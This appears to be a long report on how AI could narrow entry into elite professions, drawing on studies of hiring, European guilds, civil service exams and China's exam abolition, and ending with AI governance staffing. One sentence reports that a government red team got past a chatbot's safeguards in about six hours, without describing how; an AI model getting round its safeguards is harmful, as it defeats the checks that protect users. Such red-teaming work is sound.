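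Recruiters seem to be trusting their instincts more. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), they described using a "gut check" to reject applications that looked AI-written, including some that matched the job description suspiciously well. Such instincts are hard to test for bias, and people can easily take a background like their own as a sign of quality, as Rivera's evaluators did.

AI can also help people who have no contacts. *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers* (2026) studies a website where job seekers ask employees they have never met to recommend them. On that site, 54 per cent of requests get no offer of help. AI rewriting raised the predicted success of weaker requests by 14 per cent. The prediction comes from a model of past requests, and employees may become more wary once every request is well written.

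### Tests and AI interviews

Employers can choose applicants by test rather than by prestige, as competitive examinations for public office do. *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), by David Autor and David Scarborough, found that a test did not shut out minority applicants at one American retailer, though the fear that tests exclude disadvantaged groups is reasonable. The retailer, which had more than 1,300 shops, replaced its managers' informal judgements with a computerised test. Minority applicants scored lower on average, yet the shops hired just as many of them, and new staff of all groups stayed about 10 per cent longer. The likely reason is that managers had already been selecting for much the same qualities, only less accurately. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li later found that managers who more often overrode test results hired staff who left sooner, which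 is a reason to distrust intuition in hiring.

AI can now interview everyone who applies for a job. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants randomly assigned to an AI interviewer were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human recruiter, and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job a month later. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions for both groups.

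*Better Together* (2025), by Ada Aka and colleagues, reports an experiment on a job closer to a profession, junior programming. The researchers split 37,000 applicants between the usual CV screening and an AI interview. The same human interviewers then assessed the best candidates from both groups, without knowing how each had been selected. About 53 per cent of those chosen by the AI passed, against 29 per cent of those chosen by CV. The AI's choices also tended to be younger, with less experience and fewer advanced credentials. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI interviewer, and the study didn't record family background. Still, it is the strongest sign that AI could help beginners get past the filters employers tend to use when places are scarce.

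Candidates can use AI too. Hempton has met applicants who gave clever answers by phone but turned out to be ordinary in person, and he suspects that an AI was feeding them lines. AI that reads CVs tends to prefer text that AI wrote, though *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that simple changes to the instructions greatly reduce this bias. Meeting candidates in person prevents most cheating, but if firms meet them only at 20 universities, they go back to excluding applicants from everywhere else.

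### What fairer recruitment has achieved

An employer can judge an applicant's grades against those usual at their school, so that three Bs from a school where most pupils fail count for more than three Bs from one where most get As. Many large British law firms do this with software from the recruitment company Rare. Rare says its clients take on more disadvantaged candidates as a result, but it sells the software, and firms that buy it may already have been trying to recruit more of them. In 2018 the Bridge Group, a British organisation that researches social equality, found that state-educated solicitors early in their careers at large law firms were more likely than privately educated ones to be among the top performers. If the firms had been lowering their standards for state-school applicants, the state-educated solicitors should have been less likely to be top performers.

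The best measurement of this approach comes from university admissions. Since 1998 Texas has guaranteed places at its public universities to pupils near the top of their own high-school class, however good or bad the school. Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein found that pupils whom the rule brought to the leading campus became more likely to graduate, and probably earned more later. Those it displaced went to less selective colleges but graduated and earned about as much as they would have otherwise. Francis's "zero sum" objection doesn't hold there, because the newcomers gained more than the others lost. It is unknown whether the same is true of training contracts, since someone who misses one may not find a good substitute.

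Removing information from CVs can hurt the applicants it is meant to help. In France, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon had the public employment service send some employers CVs without names or addresses. The employers who took part became less likely to interview applicants from immigrant families and poor neighbourhoods. These were mostly firms that already treated such applicants well, and hiding the address may have stopped recruiters from making allowances for a difficult background.

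Paid internships have the strongest results, although these come from outside the elite professions. Year Up, an American charity, gives young adults from low-income homes six months of training and a six-month placement at a large company, with an allowance throughout. A government-funded trial assigned about 2,500 applicants at random, and those who got a place later earned roughly $7,000 a year more than those who didn't, a gain that lasted at least five years. Companies covered more than half the cost by paying for the interns, so they evidently found the interns useful. Most of the jobs were in IT support and the back offices of financial firms, jobs that AI may affect more than most.

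The length of a placement may matter as well as its pay. Kramarz and Skans suggest that young people with little education would gain more from a long spell with one employer than from short visits to many, because parents help by knowing their children well enough to vouch for them, and someone else at a firm would need time to know them that well. Many British firms offer school pupils from poorer areas two-week placements, which are probably too short for this.

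## Were the guilds closed to outsiders?

Critics of modern professions often compare them to guilds, the associations of craftsmen or traders that licensed most skilled work in European towns from the Middle Ages until about 1800. In most towns, only guild members could legally make or sell the goods of their trade. People usually picture guild masters as keeping strangers out and passing their places on to their sons. If that is right, guilds show what can happen when people who already have a skill decide who else may learn it.

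A boy who wanted to join a craft guild usually started as an apprentice, working for a master for several years with little or no pay. He then became a journeyman, a trained worker whom masters hired by the day. To become a master, who could run a workshop and help run the guild, he had to pay a fee and sometimes make a "masterpiece" for the guild to judge. The masters therefore trained their own future competitors. At the peak of apprenticeship in England, as many as a third of teenage boys served as apprentices, according to *The Market for Skill* (Wallis, 2025).

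### What guilds were for

*The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014) argues that guilds restricted entry to earn monopoly profits. With fewer producers, members could charge more, and they passed some of the gain to rulers who enforced their privileges. Most guilds excluded women, Jews, migrants, former serfs and anyone who couldn't afford the fee. In the sixteenth century, Parisian grocers charged a journeyman about nine years' wages to become a master. Ogilvie reasons that nobody would have paid so much for a privilege that had no effect.

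She also doubts that guilds cared much about training. In the mid-eighteenth century, fewer than half of the new masters in the Paris goldsmiths' guild had served a proper apprenticeship. About a third were masters' children who hadn't served one, and a quarter had bought special privileges. Some of the children had probably learned the trade at home, but the people who bought their way in are harder to explain if the guild's purpose was to guarantee skill.

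Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that guilds existed to pass on skill. A trained apprentice could leave for a rival master, a problem Becker later analysed. By making every master join, a guild could punish those who poached apprentices and protect the apprentices themselves, for instance by finding them a new master if theirs died. Epstein called guilds "cost sharing rather than price-fixing cartels". On this view, the entry fee was a deposit that deterred strangers from exploiting the guild for a quick profit, and masters' relatives paid little because members already knew them.

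Epstein thought guilds were too weak to be effective monopolies. In Vienna in 1736, only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 master craftsmen belonged to one. But that figure also counts against his theory that guilds stopped masters from poaching apprentices, because a guild that couldn't make most masters join could hardly have done so. Wallis (2005), in *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe*, found little evidence that guilds enforced apprenticeships successfully. Ogilvie adds that trades such as linen weaving had guilds in much of Germany but not in many parts of England, where people still learned them.

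*Gilding golden ages*, a study of Antwerp's manufacturing guilds, accepts that masterpieces and fixed terms of training may have helped to keep up quality, but argues that masters introduced them mainly to control the supply of labour and share it out among themselves. The evidence favours Ogilvie on motives, but masters who wanted to keep people out did not necessarily succeed.

### Whom guilds admitted

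In *Access to the Trade*, Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2020) collected records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21, mostly from 1600 to 1800. They measured what share were children of guild members and what share came from the town itself. If guilds had been protecting valuable privileges for insiders, both shares should have been high.

Most guilds were not closed to outsiders. Members' children made up less than a fifth of new masters in 40 per cent of guilds, and half or more in only one guild in seven. In about 60 per cent of guilds, most new masters came from outside the town. The table gives averages by region.

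| Region | New masters who were members' children | New masters from the town | Apprentices from the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Rarely above 20% | 45% | 39% |
| Low Countries | 27% | 58% | 63% |
| France | 26% | No average | 43% |
| Germany | 44% | 38% | No average |
| Spain | Mostly low, but 66% for Valencia's silk guild | Madrid 28%, Valencia 93% | 35% |

Of the three regions with an average, Germany has the highest share of members' children and the lowest share of local masters. The figure for members' children covers only nine guilds. One was the weavers' guild of Wildberg, a Black Forest town of under 2,000 people, where more than 90 per cent of weavers followed their fathers. Without Wildberg, the German average falls to 36 per cent. Few of the regional differences are statistically significant.

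Town size was a better guide to how open a guild was. Guilds in large towns admitted more outsiders than those in small ones, probably because large towns needed migrants to keep up their population and had more trouble policing unlicensed workshops. Growing towns also drew more apprentices from elsewhere. Only 12 per cent of apprentices in booming Liverpool came from the town, compared with 81 per cent in Antwerp and 70 per cent in Leiden, which were both in decline. Many guilds were in small towns, so Prak and colleagues accept that most guilds may have been fairly closed even if most masters belonged to open ones.

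Sons also follow their fathers into a trade where no guild requires it. More than 60 per cent of textile workers in industrial Lancashire had done so. A guild in which a quarter of new masters were members' children was therefore not unusually closed.

The study takes women's exclusion as given because it was nearly universal, so "open" here means open to men. Some women joined as widows or second-class members, and a few guilds were mixed or all-female, but women had almost no chance of full membership. The study also counts only children as family, so it leaves out sons-in-law. In four guilds in the German town of Hildesheim, 29 per cent of new masters were members' sons-in-law, on top of the roughly 35 per cent who were sons, though many towns gave sons-in-law no advantage.

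The figures also don't show how many people a guild turned away. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million, the clockmakers' guild allowed at most 72 masters. A guild with a limit like that could still have filled every vacancy with an outsider. So Ogilvie may be right that guilds kept numbers down, and Prak and colleagues may be right that the men who got in came from many places. A high share of outsiders also doesn't prove that poor families had a chance of getting in, since a migrant could be rich.

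### The butchers of 's-Hertogenbosch

The butchers' guild in the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch was closed to outsiders. In the late eighteenth century, every member had a father or father-in-law in the guild, and some joined as toddlers. A newcomer needed a stall in the town's meat hall, but the number of stalls was fixed, and butcher families owned them privately and kept them.

Because no one could undercut them, the butchers could keep prices high. In 1770 the commander of the local garrison complained that they were overcharging his soldiers, and the authorities let in competitors. Several new butchers settled in the town, eight of them Jewish, and sold meat outside the hall. In 1773 the guild protested that these rivals were cheaper only because their meat was bad. The authorities restored its privileges on condition that it kept its prices down. The town had some power over the guild,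 but used it to protect customers rather than people who wanted to become butchers.

### Ghent, where the rules changed three times

Ghent, in present-day Belgium, is a useful case because its rules changed while its guilds stayed much the same. Dambruyne (1998), in *Guilds, Social Mobility and Status in Sixteenth-Century Ghent*, counted how many people who were not masters' children joined under each set of rules. Until 1540 the guilds shared in the city's government and set high fees for outsiders. An outsider joining the brewers paid 3,840 groats, the local coin, while the guild's rules of 1453 charged a master's child 10.

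After the city revolted, the emperor Charles V removed the guilds from government in 1540 and cut the fee for outsiders to 240 groats in every guild. Brewers, tailors and stocking makers now had to pass a test of skill instead. Calvinist rebels restored the guilds' power in 1577, and the high fees returned, until Spain retook the city in 1584.

| Period | Guilds in city government? | Outsiders' fee to join the brewers, in days of a bricklayer's wages | New brewers a year from outside | New mercers a year from outside | New tailors a year from outside |
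|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1540 | Yes | 320 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1540–1577 | No | 20, falling to 12 | 4.3 | 14.4 | At least 8.4 |
| 1578–1584 | Yes | 320 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 1584–1600 | No | 7, falling to 6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 16.8 |

(Mercers sold cloth, metalware and other goods.)

Many more outsiders joined the guilds whenever the guilds lost political power. Fees changed at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each mattered, but the guilds clearly preferred to restrict entry. In 1579 they refused a request from the city's own Calvinist leader to admit Protestant immigrants cheaply for a few years.

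Dambruyne still thinks Ghent's guilds were less closed than historians used to believe. The mercers and tailors took in several outsiders a year even before 1540, and new masters could pay in instalments if two people guaranteed the debt. Brewing remained hard to enter after the fee fell because it also needed a lot of capital.

The pattern in Ghent did not hold everywhere. Across all the towns they studied, Prak and colleagues found that members' children made up 39 per cent of new masters where guilds had political power and 25 per cent where they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, because few towns in the sample gave guilds much power. London's guilds had political influence but still admitted many migrants.

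### What families paid

English families often paid a premium at the start of training too, to cover the gap between what an apprentice cost and what their work was worth. The government taxed these premiums for much of the eighteenth century, and Minns and Wallis used the tax records to compare trades. An unskilled building worker outside London earned about £12 a year.

| Trade | Typical (median) premium | Apprentices whose fathers were labourers | Apprentices whose fathers were gentlemen |
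|---|---|---|---|
| Footwear | £5 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Textiles | £5 | 4.6% | 10.6% |
| Clothing | £7 | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| Professions | £52.50 | 0.3% | 41.4% |

A labourer could perhaps save the £5 needed to apprentice a son to a shoemaker, about five months' pay. An apprenticeship in the professions cost more than four years' pay, and almost no labourers' sons entered them. Labourers made up about 24 per cent of workers in this period, but only 4 per cent of the apprentices in the tax records were their sons. That figure probably understates their chances, because the records leave out apprentices who paid no premium, and in seven London guilds 57 per cent paid none. Most blacksmiths' and plasterers' apprentices there paid nothing, while every stationer's apprentice paid a premium. Relatives of the master were much less likely to have to pay.

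The prices also give some support to Ogilvie's view of guild privileges. Apprentices paid an average of £119 to train with a grocer who was a citizen of London, and therefore a guild member, but £45 with one who was not. For plasterers, whose guild had lost most of its power after the Great Fire of 1666, the price was about £7 either way. Parents seem to have paid extra where membership was worth having, although the grocers in the guild may also have had better businesses.

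*Market Forces Shaping Human Capital in Eighteenth Century London* (Justman and van der Beek, 2013) uses a 1747 careers guide for parents to compare 178 London trades. Apprenticeship premiums averaged about £13. They were about 4 per cent higher in trades with 10 per cent higher wages, and about 2.5 per cent higher in trades with 10 per cent higher start-up costs, so they partly reflected what the training was worth. After allowing for the seven-year wait, even someone who valued money next year at a fifth less than money now would have gained about £14 from a skilled job that paid £12 a year more than labouring. Poor parents could therefore miss a good investment only because they had no cash and could not borrow.

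The cost of setting up as a master was a still larger obstacle. By the guide's figures, which may be on the high side, it averaged about £350 in these trades, roughly ten years' wages for a journeyman. A labourer's son could learn a trade and still spend his life working for other people. Justman and van der Beek left out shopkeeping and the liberal professions, so these figures exclude some of the most expensive careers.

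### What could happen again

Guilds took in more outsiders when their towns were growing and needed people. If AI lets law firms and banks serve their clients with fewer beginners, those firms will be more like the guilds of Antwerp than those of Liverpool. The parallel is loose, because the apprentice figures come from sixteen cities and show where people came from rather than how rich they were.

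Limiting places is not enough to make a profession hereditary. The butchers could pass their places on because they owned them, whereas a trainee post at a law firm belongs to the firm. The nearest modern case is a family business. Ghent's guilds could exclude outsiders because the people who profited from high fees also helped to run the city. Professions that set their own entry rules could also exclude outsiders by making exams or compulsory training more expensive. This is harder for solicitors in England and Wales, because the SRA sets the rules and is independent of the body that represents them.

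Guilds also struggled to stop unlicensed competitors in the suburbs. AI could create many more of these competitors by helping unqualified people draft contracts or prepare accounts. A profession could keep them out only where the law reserves the work for its members. The butchers, for example, could not keep their rivals out once the town let them in.

The comparison does not hold for what happens after training. A guild apprentice often hoped to open a rival workshop, so masters had a reason to limit numbers. The large companies that came later expected trainees to stay for years, as Helen Flood notes in her account of Wallis's research. A law firm that hopes to keep its trainees has more to gain from choosing the most able, whoever their parents are. Modern law also forbids the rules that kept women and Jews out of guilds.

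Most guild members were craftsmen and shopkeepers, so their records contain little evidence about work like a lawyer's. The eighteenth-century professions are a closer match, and poor families found them far harder to enter than shoemaking or tailoring. The premium, the fee for an apprenticeship, kept out nearly all labourers' sons, so masters didn't need a rule against them.

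## What happened when governments changed how they chose officials?

Guild records show who became a master but not how good their work was. Governments have kept fuller records of their officials, and several abruptly changed how they chose officials, so economists can compare the same offices before and after. These reforms provide evidence on whether choosing people from a closed circle lowers competence, and whether a state loses support when it closes an open route into its service.

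### Britain and America turn to examinations

In early nineteenth-century Britain, ministers filled posts by patronage, giving them to relatives, friends and people recommended by members of Parliament. In 1853 William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, asked two officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, to review the system. In their 1854 report, they complained that the civil service mainly attracted "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable". They proposed open competitive exams, promotion by merit, and separate recruitment for intellectual and routine work. Many ministers resisted, and most departments adopted open competition only after 1870.

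Gladstone did not expect exams to bring in poorer people. He told a cabinet colleague that they would strengthen the ties between "the higher classes and the possession of administrative power". Merilee Grindle, a political scientist cited in *Who Benefits from Meritocracy?* (Moreira and Pérez, 2022), argues that the English exams were meant to suit people educated at Oxford or Cambridge.

The American federal government had fewer than 5,000 employees in 1816 and more than 100,000 by the early 1880s, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*. Under the "spoils system", the party in power gave these jobs to its supporters, who often had to give it part of their wages in return. In 1881 a disappointed office seeker shot President James Garfield, who died that September. The Democrats won the House of Representatives in 1882. Republicans,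 who feared losing the presidency too, then backed reform partly to protect their own appointees from dismissal.

The Pendleton Act of 1883 required open exams for a middle layer of federal jobs, and examiners marked the papers without knowing the candidates' names. In Washington these jobs were clerical and technical posts paying between $900 and $1,800 a year. Bureau chiefs and labourers were exempt. An office with a vacancy had to choose from the four applicants with the highest scores. Managers could no longer dismiss people for refusing to give money to a party, though the act did not give anyone a job for life.

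### Governors with friends in London

Britain kept patronage for its most senior colonial posts until 1930. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2017) studied 456 governors of 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. The secretary of state for the colonies chose the governors, who normally served six years in a colony. Secretaries changed about every three years, so a governor could begin a term under a distant cousin and finish it under a stranger. Xu counted a governor and a secretary as connected if they were related closely enough, both held hereditary titles, had both gone to Eton, or had both gone to Oxford or Cambridge.

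The same governor earned about 10 per cent more when he was connected to the secretary of state. Each colony had a fixed salary, so the extra money came from moves to larger colonies. Xu found that, before 1930, a governor raised about 4 per cent less revenue in the years he was connected than in other years of the same posting. Connected governors also spent less on public works and exempted more imports from duty. In Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu says that these exemptions went to the settler elite. In 1930 an independent board took over recruitment, and the gaps in pay and revenue disappeared.

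This is good evidence that patronage weakened performance, but it doesn't show that patronage chose less able people. Xu compared each governor with himself, and a governor's ability doesn't change when a relative takes office in London. The more likely explanation is that a connected governor could expect a good next post regardless of his results. Connections can also have the opposite effect. Xu cites research finding that Chinese officials with ties to the central leadership performed better, perhaps because they needed both connections and results to win promotion.

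A separate estimate in Xu's 2017 draft does bear on ability. Because postings lasted about six years, it was partly luck whether a vacancy arose under a secretary with suitable relatives. Using this chance variation, Xu estimated that each extra year under a connected appointee cut revenue growth over the posting by 13 percentage points. The estimate doesn't separate weaker effort from poorer choices of governor, though Xu thinks both played a part. Xu's published article (2018) concludes that patronage distorted postings and reduced favoured governors' incentives, which is a claim about effort.

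Only 15 per cent of the 729 postings included a change in connection, so the revenue estimate depends on roughly 110 of them. The reform also came at the start of the Depression, which changed colonial finances everywhere. Revenue is also a debatable measure of good government, since many colonised people would have preferred lower taxes, although they gained little from tax exemptions for settlers. *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu, 2019) found that countries with more of these patronage governors still have less capacity to raise taxes. The 2017 draft put the effect at 0.7 per cent of national income for each extra year under a connected governor, which is so large that other differences between the colonies probably explain some of it.

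Colonial patronage continued after the appointment, because the patron also controlled the official's next post. A law firm that hires a partner's godson as a trainee would have the same problem only if the partner went on protecting him. We therefore can't infer from Xu's results whether a profession would have less able members if AI made it harder to enter.

### Better clerks, but not a cheaper customs service

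The Pendleton Act is a more direct test, because it changed who got the jobs. Customs duties brought in more than half of federal revenue at the time. Among customs districts, the act at first covered only those with at least 50 employees. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024) compares covered and uncovered districts to measure the reform's effect. The reform brought in employees with better professional backgrounds, and fewer of them left, but the cost of collecting revenue did not fall significantly.

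The reform had little effect partly because of a loophole. The exams applied only to customs jobs that paid at least $900, and the share of employees earning less than that nearly doubled. Politicians also still chose the district heads, whose ability seems to have affected results. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Moreira and Pérez add that the effect was still small after 20 years, so slow turnover of the old staff does not explain it. They found some signs that the exam recruits made less effort.

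Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu, who also studied the Pendleton Act, found that city post offices did improve once the act covered them, making fewer delivery errors and handling mail at lower cost. The two results together suggest that better selection can raise performance but doesn't guarantee it. Worse selection might likewise do little visible harm for years. Neither result is a good guide to work such as testing AI systems, where one expert may notice a danger that a dozen clerks would miss.

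### How a fair exam can narrow a service

In their study of Washington departments, Moreira and Pérez also examined employees' family backgrounds. They used federal staff lists from 1871 to 1893 and looked for the listed men in earlier censuses, which recorded their parents' wealth and occupations. They compared new employees in jobs that required an exam with those in exempt jobs, before and after 1883.

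Men chosen by exam came from families about six percentiles higher in the national wealth ranking. They were five percentage points more likely to have a father in a profession, compared with a usual share of 11 per cent. The share of immigrants fell by four points and the share of immigrants' children by seven. The share of Black employees was already low and did not change.

The richest fifth of families supplied about 35 per cent of recruits to these jobs both before and after the reform. The next fifth's share rose from about 15 to 25 per cent, mostly displacing recruits from the poorest fifth.

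The exams were not hard. Most clerks were tested on spelling, copying, handwriting and arithmetic, all taught in ordinary public schools. People with only that schooling were the largest group of applicants, and 55 per cent of them passed. But only 23 per cent of all those who passed in the first decade got a job. Offices chose from the top scorers, so a little more education could decide the outcome, and tutors were advertising their services within the year.

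Moreira and Pérez explain the change with a simple model in which employers weigh each applicant's education and connections. An exam increases the weight on education. The table uses invented scores out of ten for three applicants competing for two jobs. Under patronage, education counts for a quarter of the total and connections for three-quarters. The exam reverses these weights.

| Applicant | Education | Connections | Total under patronage | Total under the exam |
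|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator's nephew | 7 | 9 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Labourer's son who canvasses for the party | 4 | 8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Teacher's son who knows nobody | 8 | 3 | 4.25 | 6.75 |

The nephew gets a job with or without the exam. The exam gives the other job to the teacher's son, whom Moreira and Pérez would call an "educated outsider", instead of the labourer's son. The exam is fair in that it ignores whom people know, but it draws officials from a narrower range of backgrounds, because poor men in American cities of the 1880s could gain political connections by working for a party more easily than they could get a good education. In line with this, the shift towards better-off recruits was about twice as large in states where rich children were much more likely than poor ones to go to school.

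The evidence on social class is stronger than the evidence on outsiders. The researchers could find parents' details for only 12 per cent of the men, but the staff lists, which recorded birthplaces directly, show the same fall in immigrants. The researchers had to infer education and connections, because the censuses didn't record years of schooling and nobody listed whom a clerk knew. Exam recruits had more often worked in a profession, and fewer had grown up in Washington or come from counties that voted for the party in power. Fewer also had a father in the federal government, but that difference was not statistically significant overall. Moreira and Pérez also can't fully rule out that the reform made government jobs more prestigious and so drew richer applicants.

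Kuipers and Sahn found that civil service reforms increased immigrants' share of local government jobs in small and medium-sized American cities. The reforms often gave employees job security as well, so immigrants who already had these jobs may simply have stayed longer. Party organisations may also have done less for immigrants in these cities than in big ones.

Moreira and Pérez do not recommend a return to patronage, and poor families may have gained more from a better-run state than they lost in jobs. An exam's effect on the mix of backgrounds depends on what it replaces. The connections that help people into elite firms today come mostly through universities and professional families, not party work. Replacing these connections with an exam would therefore probably widen entry, though less if rich applicants could buy much better preparation.

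### China abolishes its examination

China's emperors began using written exams to choose officials in 605. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, from 1368, these exams were the main way into the elite. Candidates studied the Confucian classics, and clerks copied out their answers so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting. Passing even the entry-level exam brought exemption from taxes and corporal punishment, and a chance to earn a living by teaching or managing local affairs.

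Bai and Jia (2015) report in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* that about two million men entered each round of that exam and about 30,000, or 1.5 per cent, passed. If luck alone had decided the results, a man who tried ten times would have had about a one-in-seven chance of passing. Women could not enter, and one estimate suggests that only 30 to 40 per cent of households had enough land to support a candidate, though extended families sometimes paid for a promising boy. Historians find that roughly 40 to 60 per cent of successful candidates had no father or grandfather with a degree, but some of these had more distant relatives who could help. The exam was therefore partly open, and many people believed in it.

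Reformers blamed the civil service exams for China's shortage of scientists and engineers. The government planned to phase them out over ten years, but Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 persuaded it to hurry. On 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished them at every level. The government now favoured people who had studied abroad, which few ordinary families could afford.

Bai and Jia asked whether areas that lost more from the abolition of the exams turned against the dynasty. Each of China's 262 prefectures, the districts below a province, had a fixed quota of passes in the entry-level exam. The government set quotas in rough steps and almost never adjusted them for population. Two prefectures might each have a quota of 100, although one had half a million people and the other a million. A young man in the smaller one had twice the chance of passing, so he lost twice as much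 when the exam ended.

To measure opposition, Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined the main revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. In an average year, about 16 per cent of prefectures produced at least one new member. Before 1905, a prefecture's quota made no clear difference to its chance of producing one. After the abolition, a prefecture with twice as many places per head as another in the same province was about 8 percentage points more likely to produce one. In 1911, when a wave of uprisings brought down the dynasty, a prefecture with twice as many places per head was 5 percentage points more likely to have an early uprising.

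### Was it the exam?

Places with generous quotas were also richer and more important, so they might have become revolutionary anyway. Bai and Jia controlled for cities, ports, rivers and population. They also looked at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians, and found that quotas did not predict where it happened. This suggests high-quota places were not generally more rebellious. But most Boxers were landless peasants, so this is weaker evidence about educated young men, who were more likely to become revolutionaries.

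Bai and Jia also checked their result using small rivers. Counties usually formed around small rivers, and each county received its own places, so prefectures with more small rivers tended to have more places per head. Political opinion could not have affected the number of rivers. This method gave an effect about twice as large, which suggests that the simpler comparison did not overstate the effect. The method is valid only if small rivers did not influence revolution in any other way. Bai and Jia found no link between small rivers and transport, crops or floods.

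The timing is a harder problem because the largest revolutionary group, the Revolutionary Alliance, was founded in Tokyo in August 1905, a few weeks before the abolition of the exams, and recruited many Chinese students in Japan. A prefecture might have produced more revolutionaries because it had sent more students there. Bai and Jia found that prefectures with more students in Japan did produce more revolutionaries, but the link was no stronger after 1905, and the effect of quotas remained. Quotas predicted who joined the Alliance after the abolition, but not who joined in July and August. Two months is a short period for comparison, but this is what one would expect if the abolition mattered.

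Bai and Jia also considered whether abolishing the exam made the state look weak, or whether men who already had degrees rebelled to protect their position. Tax revenue did not change more in high-quota provinces, and the number of senior degree-holders in a prefecture didn't predict revolution. In the published version (2016), they favor the explanation that more people who had hoped to join the elite lost their chance in places with higher quotas.

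In *The Making of Bad Gentry* (2022), Hao, Liu and colleagues describe another way the abolition could cause unrest. They argue that local elites had collected taxes fairly honestly because corruption could cost them the chance of a higher degree. Once that chance disappeared, the elites had less reason to behave well, and protests against them rose more in prefectures where the exam had offered better prospects. Both explanations could be true, since the first is about ambitious young men turning against the dynasty and the second is about villagers turning against their local elites.

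Neither study shows how much the abolition contributed to the dynasty's fall, because comparing prefectures reveals only where unrest was greater. The Qing had also lost several wars, and many Chinese resented their Manchu rulers. The 1,277 revolutionaries were a tiny part of a country of several hundred million people, although they may have influenced many others.

AI might provoke less anger even if it closed as many careers. The Chinese government ended its exam on a single day, so every disappointed candidate knew whom to blame. If AI reduces the number of trainee places, thousands of employers will make the cuts over several years, and applicants may blame the economy, the companies or themselves. A government that closes its own entry routes by decree, as the United States did with its 2025 hiring freeze, comes closer to the Chinese case. Even then, unsuccessful applicants can look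 for work elsewhere, and in a democracy they can vote against the government instead of joining a revolution.

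## What expertise does steering AI take, and who is acquiring it?

People who steer AI do widely different jobs. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make anthrax needs different skills from a lawyer who advises a hospital on buying a chatbot. The American reformers of 1883 could test clerks on spelling and arithmetic because clerks used both every day, but no comparable test exists for people who steer AI. The table lists the main groups and the first jobs that usually prepared people for them, although many people arrive by other routes.

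| Who | What they must be able to judge | Usual first jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leaders | Whether a model is safe enough to release, and what to build next | Doctoral research, junior engineering, a start-up |
| Laboratory safety staff | Whether a test result means what it seems to mean | Research assistant, junior software engineer |
| Government evaluators | What an attacker could do with a model | The same, or junior posts in intelligence, public health or weapons inspection |
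| Legislators' advisers | Which experts to believe, and what a draft law would do | Legislative assistant, junior lawyer, policy fellow |
| Regulators | Whether a company has met a legal duty | Trainee official, junior lawyer or economist |
| Lawyers | Who is liable, and whether a contract will hold up | Law-firm associate, trainee solicitor |
| Standards writers | What a test must measure to give the same answer everywhere | Junior engineer at a manufacturer or testing firm |
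| Auditors | Whether a company's records support its claims | Trainee accountant, junior security tester |
| Financiers | Whether a company can earn back what it spends | Bank or fund analyst |

Entry-level jobs in law, accounting and finance have declined slightly so far, and those in software have declined more, partly because of AI. But very few people do the specialised work near the top of the table. The British institute that tests AI models has about 100 technical staff, while the largest American law firms cut several times that many graduate places in one year. The supply of beginners would have to fall a long way before governments ran out of candidates for a few hundred posts. Which capable people get these posts, and whether they stay, matters more than how many beginners there are. The number of beginners also matters for lawyers and auditors, who number in the hundreds of thousands.

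Employers also influence who does less visible work, such as writing technical standards. Writing a standard takes years of meetings, and most committee members need an employer to pay for their time. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the committee drafting standards for the EU's AI Act, of whom 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies.

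### Government evaluators

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes its staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Xander Davies, who was 25 and had studied at Harvard, led a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

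The institute's leaders come from a few employers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist and the research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. According to UKTN (2026), the institute appointed Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder who had helped set it up, as its director in August 2026. His predecessor returned to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

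The AI Security Institute's recruitment notice *Misuse Red Team* is open to junior researchers and offers £65,000 to £75,000 at the lowest level and £145,000 at the highest. It lists publications in leading machine-learning journals or conferences among the signs of a good candidate, though the list is not meant as a set of requirements. Someone who has already published has usually spent time in a university laboratory or on a research fellowship. The post is therefore not really open to beginners, much like the entry-level jobs that PwC found called for senior skills.

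The American counterpart opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts a temporary loan as well, which brings the figure to about $15 million. It estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it, and allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, including overheads. At that rate, the centre's current funding would cover about 30 to 45 people, with nothing left for computing.

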